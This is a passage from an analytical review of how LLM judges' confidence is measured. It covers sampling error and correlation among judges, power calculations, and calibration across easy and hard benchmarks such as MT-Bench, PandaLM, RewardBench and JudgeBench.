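Here p₁ and p₂ are the judge's probabilities that answer A is better when A comes first and second, respectively. In the example they are 0.95 and 0.05, so c is 0.50. On this measure, the upper limit for Qwen2.5-7B falls by 0.125, from 0.881 on MT-Bench to 0.756 on JudgeBench, compared with a drop of 0.039 when the judge sees each pair in only one order. For Qwen2.5-14B, the corresponding drops are 0.104 and 0.019. A judge with almost the same single-order confidence on two test sets can thus be much less consistent on one of them.

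## How should a confidence shift be measured, and do the reported shifts hold up?

Xie and colleagues found twelve shifts with the default prompt. Only GPT-4o's rise of 0.110 in pairwise comparison is clearly too large to be due to chance in which questions the test sets contain. Llama-3-70B's fall of 0.096 in single-answer grading is probably real too, as is the average rise in pairwise comparison. It is much less clear that unfamiliarity caused any of these shifts, because MT-Bench and PandaLM also differ in difficulty and nobody measured how familiar either was to the judges.

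### Sampling error in the published shifts

The judges ran without random sampling, so a second run on the same 250 questions should give nearly the same means. For those particular questions, the shifts are simply facts. But Xie and colleagues draw a conclusion about kinds of task, and other questions of the same kinds would have given other means. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats the questions in a test set as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. The standard error is the typical amount by which a result would vary from one draw to the next. For the difference between the means of two test sets, it is

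SE = √(s₁² / n₁ + s₂² / n₂)

where n is the number of questions in a set and s is the standard deviation of confidence from one question to another. Xie and colleagues report neither standard errors nor standard deviations, so the figures below are original calculations from assumed values of s, not results from their paper. With s = 0.2 on both sets, the standard error is 0.2 × √(1/80 + 1/170) = 0.027. If the two kinds of task had no true difference, the measured shift would still be 0.022 on average, ignoring its sign.

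| Standard deviation of confidence | Standard error of the shift | Mean absolute shift by chance | 95% range by chance | Published shifts outside that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.011 | ±0.027 | 9 of 12 |
| 0.2 | 0.027 | 0.022 | ±0.053 | 4 of 12 |
| 0.3 | 0.041 | 0.032 | ±0.080 | 2 of 12 |

The middle row is a sensible default for pairwise comparison because confidences spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 would have a standard deviation of 0.19. On that assumption, the published mean absolute shifts of 0.042 and 0.053 are about twice what chance would produce. The four individual shifts outside the range are from GPT-4o (+0.110 in pairwise comparison and +0.056 in single-answer grading) and Llama-3-70B (+0.058 and −0.096).

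Running twelve tests at the 5% level also makes a false alarm more likely than running one. Holm's correction accounts for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next smallest with 0.05/11, and so on. The Python library *evalci* (2026) applies it to every comparison in an analysis, so that researchers can't correct only for the ones they choose to report. After the correction, all nine shifts remain significant if s is 0.1, the +0.110 and −0.096 shifts do if s is 0.2, and none does if s is 0.3.

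The published means limit how large the standard deviation s can be. For values between a and b with mean m, s can't exceed √((m − a)(b − m)). If the three verdicts take up nearly all the probability, pairwise confidence lies between 1/3 and 1, so GPT-4o's standard deviation was at most 0.33 on MT-Bench and 0.30 on PandaLM. Even at these maximums, which would require every confidence value to be about 1/3 or 1, the shift of +0.110 is 2.5 standard errors from zero. Llama-3-70B's shift of −0.096 is only 1.6 standard errors from zero at its own maximum standard deviations, so it is convincing only if the actual spread was smaller. Its rise of 0.146 with the chain-of-thought prompt is at least 3.5 standard errors from zero whatever the spread, so this judge's confidence does seem to depend on the test set.

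All of these figures rely on the central limit theorem, the usual justification for treating a mean as normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that such error bars are usually far too narrow on test sets with fewer than a few hundred items, and both sets here are that small. The approximation is likely to be worst for chain-of-thought prompts, where most confidences are close to 1 and a few low ones determine the mean. I would therefore disregard the shifts that barely clear the threshold.

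### Six judges are not six independent tests

In pairwise comparison, all six general-purpose judges were more confident on PandaLM than on MT-Bench. If there were no true difference and the judges' sampling errors were independent, all six shifts would have the same sign only 3% of the time (2 × (1/2)⁶). But the judges all evaluated the same questions and answers, so if MT-Bench happens to include several pairs that are hard to separate, all six will be less confident. With a correlation of 0.5 between their sampling errors, the chance that all six shifts have the same sign rises to 2/7, or 29%.

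A standard formula converts k correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

k_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine judges from seven model families. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, with labels from 100 people per item. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Other panels gave a range of values. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten verdict-givers (five open-weight models with two prompts each) and 0.56 among three frontier judges from different companies.

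At Kohli's correlation, six judges provide about as much information as two independent ones. The average pairwise shift of 0.053 then has a standard error of 0.019 (again with s = 0.2) and lies 2.8 standard errors from zero, compared with 4.7 if the judges were fully independent and 1.9 if they were fully dependent. The average rise is therefore probably real, though less certain than the agreement among six judges suggests. This estimate relies on published correlations between judges' errors, and their confidence may be more or less correlated than their errors.

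The safest approach is to count each question once as evidence, however many judges read it. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ten judges cast 1,000 votes on 100 pairs of answers. The difference between the two sides was significant when each vote counted separately (z = 2.03), but not when each pair counted once (z = 1.52). The two methods disagreed in this way in 28% of resampled 100-pair panels on one part of the benchmark, and in at most 2% on maths.

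Asking one judge about each pair in both orders creates the same problem, because it gives 340 confidences on PandaLM from only 170 questions. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which adds the covariance between results that share a question or source text. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. The Olympic test set of Xie and colleagues also has this problem, since its 220 pairs of answers share only 50 instructions. If confidences on the same instruction correlate at 0.5, those pairs carry about as much information as 81 independent ones.

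### How many questions does it take?

Power is the chance that a test detects a difference that really exists. Adapting Miller's sample-size formula to two separate sets of equal size gives

n = 2s² · (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

where δ is the shift to detect, 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and 0.84 sets the power at 80%. For a shift of 0.05 with s = 0.2, n is about 250 questions per set. It falls to 63 if s is 0.1 and rises to 565 if s is 0.3. A shift of 0.02 would take about 1,570 questions per set with s = 0.2.

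With sets of 80 and 170 questions, Xie and colleagues had about a 45% chance of detecting a true shift of 0.05, so the small shifts in their results are not evidence that those judges are stable. Adding new questions to the unfamiliar set wouldn't fully solve this, because MT-Bench has only 80 first-turn questions. Even with an unlimited number of unfamiliar questions, the smallest shift detectable with 80% power would be 0.063. Using the second turns as well, or answers from more candidate models, would help somewhat, but the extra results would be clustered within the same 80 questions.

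Writing a new variant of each old question and comparing confidence within each pair takes fewer questions. If the confidences in a pair correlate at 0.5, about 126 pairs are enough to detect a shift of 0.05, half as many questions as two unrelated sets would need. Miller gets the same gain by comparing two models on identical questions.

### What else could explain a shift?

Suppose a judge has the following mean confidences (the numbers are invented):

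| | Easy to judge | Hard to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.86 | 0.71 |

Unfamiliarity lowers this judge's confidence by 0.04 on both easy and hard questions, but comparing only the familiar, hard questions with the unfamiliar, easy ones shows a rise of 0.11. MT-Bench and PandaLM may well differ in difficulty in this way, and they also differ in their mix of tasks. A rise like GPT-4o's could therefore occur whether unfamiliarity raises confidence, lowers it or has no effect.

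Response confidence may look steady largely because it averages over many tokens the model is almost certain of. In a 200-token answer, for example, 150 tokens might have a probability of 0.99 while the other 50 average 0.60. If the average for those 50 rises to 0.65, response confidence rises from 0.8925 to 0.905. The increase of 0.05 on the less certain tokens becomes an increase of only 0.0125 over the whole answer, close to the average difference of 0.014 that Xie and colleagues measured.

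The paper's appendix also gives a reason to doubt such small differences. It lists Llama-2-7B's response confidence on MT-Bench separately for each judge and prompt in single-answer grading. The candidate and the questions are the same throughout, so the figure should barely change, yet it runs from 0.905 to 0.946, a spread about three times the average difference between the test sets. The paper doesn't explain this variation.

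In single-answer grading, a judge evenly torn between 6 and 7 has the same confidence as one evenly torn between 2 and 9, although the standard deviation of the score is 0.5 points for the first and 3.5 for the second. The scale can also create an apparent shift when the amount of doubt is constant, because confidence depends on where an answer falls on the scale. Suppose a judge's opinion of an answer is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and the probability of each score is the area within half a point of it. If the curve is centred on 7.0, the judge's confidence in a score of 7 is 0.60. If it is centred on 6.5, confidence drops to 0.45. If it is centred on 9, the top of the scale, confidence is 0.80, because the probability of a 9 also includes the area above 9.5.

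Much of this will average out across a test set with answers of varied quality, but it won't disappear if many answers bunch around one level or if one set has more answers near the top. All six judges gave higher scores on PandaLM, so the ceiling may have raised their confidence there a little. Without the full score distributions, we can't tell how much of Llama-3-70B's fall of 0.096 came from hesitation between neighbouring scores.

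The study has several strengths. Xie and colleagues kept the judges, prompt and candidate models the same across the two test sets and presented each pair in both orders. They also reported every judge's mean confidence under three prompts, which makes recalculation possible. Their basic claim that evaluation confidence is sensitive to the data holds for GPT-4o even under the least favourable assumptions about sampling error.

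Their comparison of three confidence measures on MT-Bench offers some further support. Llama-2-70B ranks first on all three, but the rest of the ranking is less consistent. Across the six judges, token probability has a rank correlation of 0.89 with agreement among 10 samples, but only 0.49 with stated confidence. GPT-4o, the judge with the largest pairwise shift, ranks last by token probability and third by stated confidence. Without the same comparison on PandaLM, it is unclear whether GPT-4o's shift would appear with either of the other two measures.

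### Do judges repeat their own verdicts?

Running a judge once at temperature 0 removes the visible randomness, which can be misleading. Little is lost if the prompt asks for the verdict first, because the verdict token's probability describes how often the judge would choose that verdict over many samples. Miller recommends using such probabilities directly where they are available. But if the judge writes its reasoning first, a single run captures only one of the many explanations it might have written. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, call this "fixed randomness".

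They had three small judges choose the best of five answers, 100 times per question, changing only the random seed. Their reliability measure, McDonald's omega, estimates how much of the variation in verdicts reflects stable judgment rather than noise. At temperature 0 it was exactly 1, because the seed has no effect there. At temperatures between 0.25 and 1, it ranged from 0.42 to 0.80 across judges and test sets. For every judge at every temperature tested above 0, it was lower on MT-Bench than on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. However, the MT-Bench part used only one question per category.

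Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found a similar difference with larger judges. They ran three judges three times each and measured self-agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On SummaC, where the judge decides whether a summary is consistent with its source, alpha was 0.33 for Llama-3.1-70B, 0.63 for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. On MT-Bench it was 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56, in the same order. Even Qwen3-32B, the most consistent judge, gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. Repeatability can therefore shift between test sets, as token confidence can, but a study run at temperature 0 wouldn't show this.

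Turning off sampling didn't make these judges more accurate, either; their verdicts were about as accurate as those from a single sampled run. On SummaC, Llama-3.1-70B had a balanced accuracy of 58.4% without sampling, 59.1% on an average sampled run and 61.4% by majority vote over three runs. The three methods ranked in the same order for the other two judges.

Averages over a test set vary much less between runs than individual verdicts do. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public-sector uses, reran GPT-4o mini ten times on 200 items per task. The 95% intervals for the mean scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. If confidence behaves similarly, rerunning the judge adds much less uncertainty to a confidence shift than the choice of questions does, though the variation between runs could still matter for shifts of 0.01 or 0.02.

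A judge can also be highly repeatable but biased or inaccurate. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges at temperature 0. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had test–retest reliability above 0.95, but Qwen favoured the answer in one position about 69% of the time and Gemini about 63%, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama-3-8B gave identical scores in three runs 97.3% of the time, yet the correlation between its scores and human ratings was 0.03 for maths answers and 0.59 for factual questions. If confidence were measured by agreement among repeated samples, this judge would look highly confident on both.

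### A procedure for measuring a shift

No published study of judges' confidence seems to do all of the following, but each step uses an existing method.

1. Fix the judge version, the prompt, the set of allowed verdicts and the candidate models, and have the same candidates answer both sets of questions. Then repeat the measurement under a few harmless variations, such as swapped answers or slightly different grading criteria. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, offer a model for separating these effects. They split the log-odds of each verdict into the panel's underlying preference on that item, each judge's lean, the effect of the condition on all judges, and its extra effect on one judge. Their model has no term for the test set, but adding one would be straightforward. A shift smaller than the effect of a harmless rewording has little practical meaning.

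2. Measure familiarity. The most dependable way is to write questions after the judge's training ended, about events or material that didn't exist before. The Olympic set qualifies for the judges in Xie and colleagues' study. With chain-of-thought prompts, the six general-purpose judges averaged 0.977 on it and 0.972 on MT-Bench, with two judges more confident and four less, which hardly suggests that new material unsettles them. The comparison is loose, though, because the candidate models were different.

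Contamination tests can check older questions for signs of memorisation. One method compares the probability a model assigns to a test file in its published order with the probabilities it assigns to shuffled copies. Only a model trained on the file should consistently assign a higher probability to the published order. Another method uses the least probable words in a text, which tend to have higher probabilities if the model was trained on that text. Xie and colleagues cite work on both methods but apply neither. Both require the probabilities the model assigns to the input text, so they are hard to use with closed commercial judges.

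A classifier trained to tell the two sets apart, like the one Afrin and Shihab used, can show how different the questions are. This measures distribution shift more than familiarity, because two sets can look completely different and still both be in the judge's training data.

3. Match difficulty, with familiar and unfamiliar questions at both an easy and a hard level. The rating of difficulty shouldn't come from the judge under test. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* used the error rates of a separate group of judges, and Kohli used the amount of disagreement among human annotators. With s = 0.2, about 126 questions in each of the four groups are enough to detect an average familiarity effect of 0.05, which is the same total as two sets of 250. Finding out whether the effect differs by 0.05 between easy and hard questions takes four times as many.

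4. Report each judge's shift with its sign, along with the whole distribution of confidences on each set. A mean can stay the same while the confidences move to both extremes, and this would change how many verdicts pass a cut-off. In single-answer grading, add the standard deviation of the score or the total probability within one point of the chosen score. Either would separate hesitation between 6 and 7 from real doubt about quality. In pairwise comparison, give the share of ties as well.

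5. Resample by question to get an interval. Draw questions at random with replacement until each set is back to its original size, keep every judge, order and candidate answer that belongs to a drawn question, and recompute the shift. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Because all judges stay attached to the same questions, the method accounts for their correlation without anyone having to estimate it. It does not cure the problem of very small sets.

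6. Repeat everything with a second measure of confidence. For judges that reason first, one option is to sample several explanations and average the probability of the same verdict over all of them. Averaging the confidence of whichever verdict each run reached would defeat the purpose, because it would leave out any disagreement between the explanations.

Wagner, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Black-box Uncertainty Quantification Method for LLM-as-a-Judge*, go further and make the judge argue for every option, then average each option's probability over all the arguments. An option with a probability of 0.95 after the argument for it and 0.85 after the argument against it averages 0.90, while one that drops from 0.95 to 0.10 averages 0.525. With three possible verdicts, this takes three written arguments and nine probability readings per item. Verdicts with low uncertainty on this measure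 were more often correct. However, the measure partly reflects how easily a one-sided argument sways the judge, which might change between test sets for reasons unrelated to its confidence.

7. Label a random sample of verdicts from both sets as right or wrong. Without labels, a fall in confidence could be a sensible response to harder questions or a new fault in a judge that is as accurate as before. A hundred labels per set would pin down an accuracy of 75% to within about 8.5 percentage points either way, which is enough to reveal a collapse but not a decline of a few points.

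## Does a judge's confidence fall when its accuracy falls?

A judge's confidence usually falls when its accuracy falls, but by much less. Radharapu and colleagues tested eight judges on an easy benchmark and a hard one, and accuracy was 4 to 30 points lower on the hard one. Stated confidence probably fell by far less, and for some judges it may not have fallen at all. A judge that looks well calibrated on familiar, easy material can therefore be badly overconfident on harder material. Recent models show a similar pattern when they answer questions themselves, although it is much weaker in models that reason first.

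### Confidence on the Olympic questions

Xie and colleagues wrote the test set Olympic 2024 about events after the judges' training. They needed unfamiliar material to test ConfiLM, a judge they had trained to use the answering models' confidence in their responses. The set has ten instructions each in writing, role-play, maths, reasoning and information extraction. Four open-weight models of about 7 billion parameters wrote the answers. Two annotators labelled the better answer in each pair, and a third settled disagreements. Xie and colleagues dropped pairs that the annotators found poor or too hard to evaluate, which left 220 pairs and an agreement rate of 97%. The labels are therefore unusually clear, and the judges' mistakes are unlikely to come from differences of taste.

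All six general-purpose judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The table shows each judge's F1 score, mean confidence, and accuracy within each confidence band.

| Judge | F1 | Mean confidence | Above 0.8 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.2–0.4 | Below 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.678 | 0.968 | 0.684 | 0.625 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.677 | 0.986 | 0.721 | 0.625 | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.000 |
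| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.637 | 0.977 | 0.634 | 0.556 | 0.400 | 0.333 | 0.125 |
| Qwen2-72B | 0.631 | 0.978 | 0.668 | 0.600 | 0.571 | 0.500 | 0.000 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.542 | 0.981 | 0.680 | 0.364 | 0.200 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.534 | 0.973 | 0.579 | 0.267 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

GPT-4o had the highest F1 score and the lowest confidence. GPT-4o-mini reached 0.687 when the prompt also described how confident each candidate had been. Across the six judges, F1 varied by 0.144 and confidence by 0.018, and the correlation between them was 0.02. Six judges are too few to establish a correlation, but mean confidence would have been a poor way to choose among them.

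Xie and colleagues conclude from the bands that judges are more reliable when they are more confident. This is broadly true, but the low bands must contain very few verdicts. If a share q of GPT-4o's verdicts had a confidence below 0.8, and all the others had a confidence of 1, the mean would be below 1 − 0.2q. Since the mean is 0.968,

q ≤ (1 − 0.968) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.16

At most 16% of GPT-4o's verdicts have a confidence below 0.8, and at most 8% have one below 0.6. The accuracies also look like fractions with small denominators: 0.222 is 2/9, 0.571 is 4/7 and 0.364 is 4/11. One more correct verdict in such a band could change its accuracy by ten points.

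The lowest bands are also odd, because a judge that picks the most probable of three verdicts should have a confidence of at least a third, unless much of the probability goes to tokens that aren't verdicts. Some of these cases may be formatting failures. Others may be ties, which would always count as wrong because the human labels don't include any.

In the top band, which holds the great majority of GPT-4o's verdicts, its average confidence must be at least 0.968, but its accuracy was 0.684, so it was overconfident by at least 28 percentage points on average. Discarding verdicts with confidence below 0.8 would have raised its accuracy by less than three points.

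Confidence also seems to have stayed high in writing, the category where judges did worst. The six judges averaged an F1 of 0.38 in writing, compared with 0.74 in maths. Xie and colleagues don't report confidence by category, but GPT-4o's overall mean sets a minimum for writing. If writing made up a fifth of the pairs, GPT-4o's mean confidence there was at least 0.84, while its F1 was 0.391. That minimum assumes it was completely certain about every other pair.

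Under the same chain-of-thought format, GPT-4o's confidence in pairwise comparison was 0.940 on MT-Bench, 0.966 on PandaLM and 0.968 on Olympic 2024, the newest material. These figures are only loosely comparable because the candidate models differed. The Olympic 2024 result shows that high confidence can accompany poor accuracy on new material. Without labels for the other two sets, however, nobody knows whether GPT-4o was more accurate on them, so the result can't show whether its accuracy fell while its confidence did not.

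Much of the high confidence on Olympic 2024 probably comes from the chain-of-thought format. PandaLM-7B, which gives its verdict before any explanation, had a mean confidence of 0.712 and an F1 of 0.560 (0.476 in the paper's appendix). The larger Prometheus 2 model, which reasons first, had almost the same F1, 0.556, but a confidence of 0.965.

### The same judges on an easy and a hard benchmark

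Radharapu and colleagues came closer to a direct test by measuring the same judges' accuracy and calibration on two labelled sets, the easier RewardBench and a harder 620-pair version of JudgeBench. Each judge reasoned first, then gave its verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100. Five of the judges were general-purpose models. The other three, called J1, were versions of the same Llama and Qwen models trained specifically to judge.

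The study doesn't report mean confidence, but accuracy and ECE put limits on it, as they did for the judges in Badshah and colleagues' study. The last two columns give the possible range of mean confidence on RewardBench (accuracy plus or minus ECE) and its upper limit on JudgeBench.

| Judge | Accuracy: RewardBench | Accuracy: JudgeBench | ECE: RewardBench | ECE: JudgeBench | Confidence: RewardBench | Confidence: JudgeBench, at most |
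|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.743 | 0.549 | 0.038 | 0.188 | 0.705–0.781 | 0.737 |
| Llama 70B | 0.890 | 0.644 | 0.045 | 0.145 | 0.845–0.935 | 0.789 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.938 | 0.797 | 0.027 | 0.107 | 0.911–0.965 | 0.904 |
| J1 Llama 8B | 0.844 | 0.549 | 0.007 | 0.263 | 0.837–0.851 | 0.812 |
| J1 Llama 70B | 0.944 | 0.669 | 0.078 | 0.155 | 0.866–1.000 | 0.824 |
| J1 Qwen 32B | 0.943 | 0.776 | 0.043 | 0.113 | 0.900–0.986 | 0.889 |
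| Llama Scout | 0.621 | 0.578 | 0.067 | 0.131 | 0.554–0.688 | 0.709 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.923 | 0.797 | 0.019 | 0.127 | 0.904–0.942 | 0.924 |

Radharapu and colleagues found that stated confidence on JudgeBench was generally too high. If a judge was overconfident at every level of confidence, its true mean confidence equals the upper limit in the last column. On that assumption, J1 Llama 8B's confidence fell by only 0.025 to 0.039 while its accuracy fell by 0.295. Llama 70B's confidence fell more, by 0.056 to 0.146, while its accuracy fell by 0.246. GPT-OSS-20B's confidence changed by at most 0.02 in either direction, although its accuracy fell by 0.126.

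Low calibration error on one easy benchmark is weak evidence that a judge's confidence distinguishes its right verdicts from its wrong ones, because a judge can achieve it by reporting the same confidence every time. A judge that always reported 0.84 would have an ECE of 0.004 on a set where it was right 84.4% of the time, and 0.291 on a set where it was right 54.9% of the time. J1 Llama 8B's ECE was close to these figures, at 0.007 on RewardBench and 0.263 on JudgeBench. Its confidence also barely separated right verdicts from wrong ones on JudgeBench, with an AUROC of 0.535.

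The gap is even larger within the researchers' other test data, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). GPT-OSS-20B judged 95.3% of the maths pairs correctly, with a calibration error of 0.012, and 53.3% of the pairs of short Python programs, with a calibration error of 0.365. On the same assumption of overconfidence, its mean confidence was about 0.04 to 0.07 lower on the Python pairs, while its accuracy was 0.42 lower.

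Measuring confidence by agreement among ten samples doesn't solve the problem. Qwen 32B was more accurate on the maths pairs (0.956) than on the programming pairs (0.673), but the agreement measure's expected calibration error (ECE) was also higher on maths, at 0.295 compared with 0.041. The judge tended to be underconfident by this measure. If it was underconfident throughout the maths pairs, its mean confidence there was about 0.66, compared with 0.63 to 0.71 on programming. Its confidence would then be roughly the same on both sets, and close to its accuracy only on the harder one. J1 Qwen 32B showed a similar pattern, with an ECE of 0.251 on RewardBench and 0.124 on JudgeBench.

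### Can hidden states give a better reading?

Radharapu and colleagues also tried reading confidence from a judge's hidden state, the long list of numbers that each layer of the model computes for each token. They trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of those numbers:

c = w · h + b

Here h is the hidden state at the last token, and the weights w and the constant b are learned in training. The probe was trained on 4,000 PPE verdicts labelled right or wrong, half on human preferences and half on objectively correct answers. Training minimised the Brier score, and the probe's output was clipped to between 0 and 1. Layers near the middle of the model worked best. Unlike repeated sampling, the probe adds almost no computation.

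The table compares the ECE of stated confidence with the ECE of the probe for the six dense Llama and Qwen judges, which use their whole network for each token.

| Judge | JudgeBench: stated | JudgeBench: probe | RewardBench: stated | RewardBench: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.188 | 0.119 | 0.038 | 0.145 |
| Llama 70B | 0.145 | 0.077 | 0.045 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.107 | 0.059 | 0.027 | 0.106 |
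| J1 Llama 8B | 0.263 | 0.135 | 0.007 | 0.190 |
| J1 Llama 70B | 0.155 | 0.074 | 0.078 | 0.140 |
| J1 Qwen 32B | 0.113 | 0.048 | 0.043 | 0.128 |
| Mean | 0.162 | 0.085 | 0.040 | 0.129 |

For every judge, the probe did better than stated confidence on JudgeBench and worse on RewardBench. Their average error across the two benchmarks was about the same (0.107 for the probe and 0.101 for stated confidence). Radharapu and colleagues attribute this pattern to the probe's conservative estimates. They argue that such estimates are preferable where false confidence is harmful, such as in medicine or law, and this seems reasonable.

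However, much of the probe's advantage on JudgeBench may come from how accurate the judges were on the probe's training data. Averaged over all eight judges, accuracy was 0.63 on PPE's human preferences and between 0.58 and 0.79 on its objective tasks, much closer to JudgeBench (0.67) than to RewardBench (0.86). A probe trained on such data would tend to give moderate confidence scores on any benchmark.

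A rough calculation supports this. Suppose each judge always reported its average PPE accuracy as its confidence, with preference and objective tasks weighted equally. This constant confidence would carry no information about individual verdicts, but its mean ECE on JudgeBench, the hard benchmark, would be about 0.04, half that of the probe. On RewardBench, it would be about 0.22. The comparison is slightly unfair to the probe, because chance variation inflates ECE when confidences are spread over several groups.

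The probe contains some information. On RewardBench it did better than the constant would have, and for Llama 70B its mean confidence was at least 0.10 higher on RewardBench than on JudgeBench. But on JudgeBench it ranked individual verdicts only slightly better than stated confidence did for Qwen 32B (AUROC 0.712 against 0.692) and Llama 70B (0.581 against 0.580), and it did worse for GPT-OSS-20B (0.620 against 0.645).

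The method also needs labelled verdicts for training and access to the judge's hidden states, which rules out most commercial models. A new version of the judge may need a new probe.

### Fourteen judges on JudgeBench

Tian and colleagues compared 14 LLM judges on one hard set, the 350 pairs of JudgeBench, and asked each judge for a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100. The table shows half of the judges, with the same upper limit on mean confidence as before.

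| Judge | Accuracy | ECE | Mean confidence, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.774 | 0.118 | 0.892 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.769 | 0.121 | 0.889 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.643 | 0.180 | 0.823 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.631 | 0.264 | 0.895 |
| GPT-4o | 0.497 | 0.393 | 0.890 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.420 | 0.474 | 0.894 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.203 | 0.742 | 0.945 |

Accuracy in the full group ranges from 20% to 77%, but the upper limits on mean confidence for 13 of the 14 judges lie between 0.82 and 0.95. The exception is Gemini 2.5 Flash, with an accuracy of 39.4% and a limit of 0.699. Tian and colleagues found that most judges were overconfident, so these limits are probably close to the true means. Weak judges therefore reported about as much confidence as strong ones.

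The lowest accuracies are below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, and the paper doesn't explain why. A likely reason is that JudgeBench counts it as an error when a judge gives contradictory verdicts in the two answer orders. Random guessing would then score 25%, close to GPT-4.1-nano's 27%.

If Tian and colleagues did use this rule, it would exaggerate overconfidence. Suppose a judge is right 75% of the time in each order, with independent errors, and always reports a confidence of 0.75. It is perfectly calibrated on single verdicts, but it is right in both orders only 56% of the time (0.75 × 0.75), so under the rule it would appear overconfident by 0.19. This could account for some of the overconfidence in the table, though hardly for a gap of 0.74.

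Other ways of measuring confidence made calibration worse for GPT-4.1 but better for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4.1's ECE was 0.264 with stated confidence, 0.349 with agreement among ten samples and 0.345 with token probabilities. DeepSeek-R1's was 0.121, 0.072 and 0.068, respectively. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) sorted 490 pairs by the judge's probability that answer A was better, and its results favour stated probabilities. In the top band, token probabilities averaged 0.98, but answer A won only 61% of the time. Stated probabilities in the top band averaged 0.88, and answer A won 76% of the time.

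An overconfident judge's confidence can still help show which of its verdicts are more likely to be right. GPT-4.1 gave a confidence within 10 points of either end of the scale on 38% of pairs, and it was right on 83% of those, compared with 63% overall. Mistral-Nemo gave such extreme confidence on 89% of pairs, and it was right on 20% of those, no better than on the whole set. So extreme confidence from a weak judge may be useless even where the same confidence from a stronger judge is helpful.

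### An earlier result: unfamiliar answers and unfamiliar questions

Researchers had seen accuracy fall faster than confidence before LLM judges were common. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023), LeVine, Pikus and colleagues studied a reward model that chose between two summaries of a text. They converted its two scores into a probability for the better one. They made the material unfamiliar by translating the English text, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

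| Text to summarise | Summaries | Accuracy | ECE | Mean confidence, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 0.723 | 0.145 | 0.868 |
| Translated | English | 0.703 | 0.108 | 0.811 |
| English | Translated | 0.657 | 0.200 | 0.857 |
| Translated | Translated | 0.644 | 0.198 | 0.842 |

Unfamiliar answers (here, the summaries) cut accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7%, while unfamiliar questions (the texts) cut it by only two percentage points. If the model was overconfident throughout, the upper limits are its true mean confidence levels, and confidence fell more with unfamiliar texts (by 0.057) than with unfamiliar summaries (by 0.011), even though accuracy fell less. In that case, a drop in confidence could be a sign of unfamiliar questions that the model can still handle.

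LeVine and colleagues next varied the size of the shift by randomly inserting, deleting or replacing words. As they distorted the answers more, accuracy fell first while confidence stayed high. With heavier distortion, confidence dropped quickly to match accuracy. Calibration was therefore worst for mildly unfamiliar answers and excellent for near-gibberish, even better than for normal text. The translated answers behaved like text with about 15% of its words disturbed, a level at which confidence had not yet fallen as far as accuracy.

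The worrying case is thus an answer that looks normal but differs enough to mislead the model. JudgeBench's subtly wrong answers arguably fit this description. But the reward model was a small classifier that produced scores without writing text, and LeVine and colleagues acknowledge that random word changes don't resemble most real shifts. The original preference between two summaries also may not hold once both are badly garbled. The study suggests what to look for in an LLM judge, but it can't establish how today's judges behave.

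### Newer models are better at this when they answer questions

Published measurements of frontier judges' confidence are scarce. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested six frontier judges in 2026 and found the 21-point drop in accuracy from RewardBench to PKU-SafeRLHF mentioned earlier. On PKU-SafeRLHF, most of their advantage over open-weight judges disappeared. The study measured errors and agreement between judges, but not each judge's own confidence. Its results give a reason for caution about using agreement as a substitute for confidence, since agreement can stay high when judges share a mistake. On RewardBench, the errors of a group of Gemini judges had an average correlation of 0.43, compared with 0.22 for open-weight judges doing the same comparisons.

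*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2025 and 2026 on question answering. Their confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%. The models were overconfident on difficult logic problems but underconfident on easier science and reading questions. Psychologists have long observed this pattern in people and call it the hard–easy effect.

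Michael and colleagues then built LifeEval, a test that varies the difficulty while keeping the task the same. The model receives a person's sex and minimum age, predicts their age at death, and gives the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supply the true probability. Confidence fell as difficulty rose, but by less than the true probability did. Between the twenty-year and one-year margins, average confidence fell 46 points, from 80.5% to 34.2%, while the true probability fell 82 points, from 92.0% to 9.6%.

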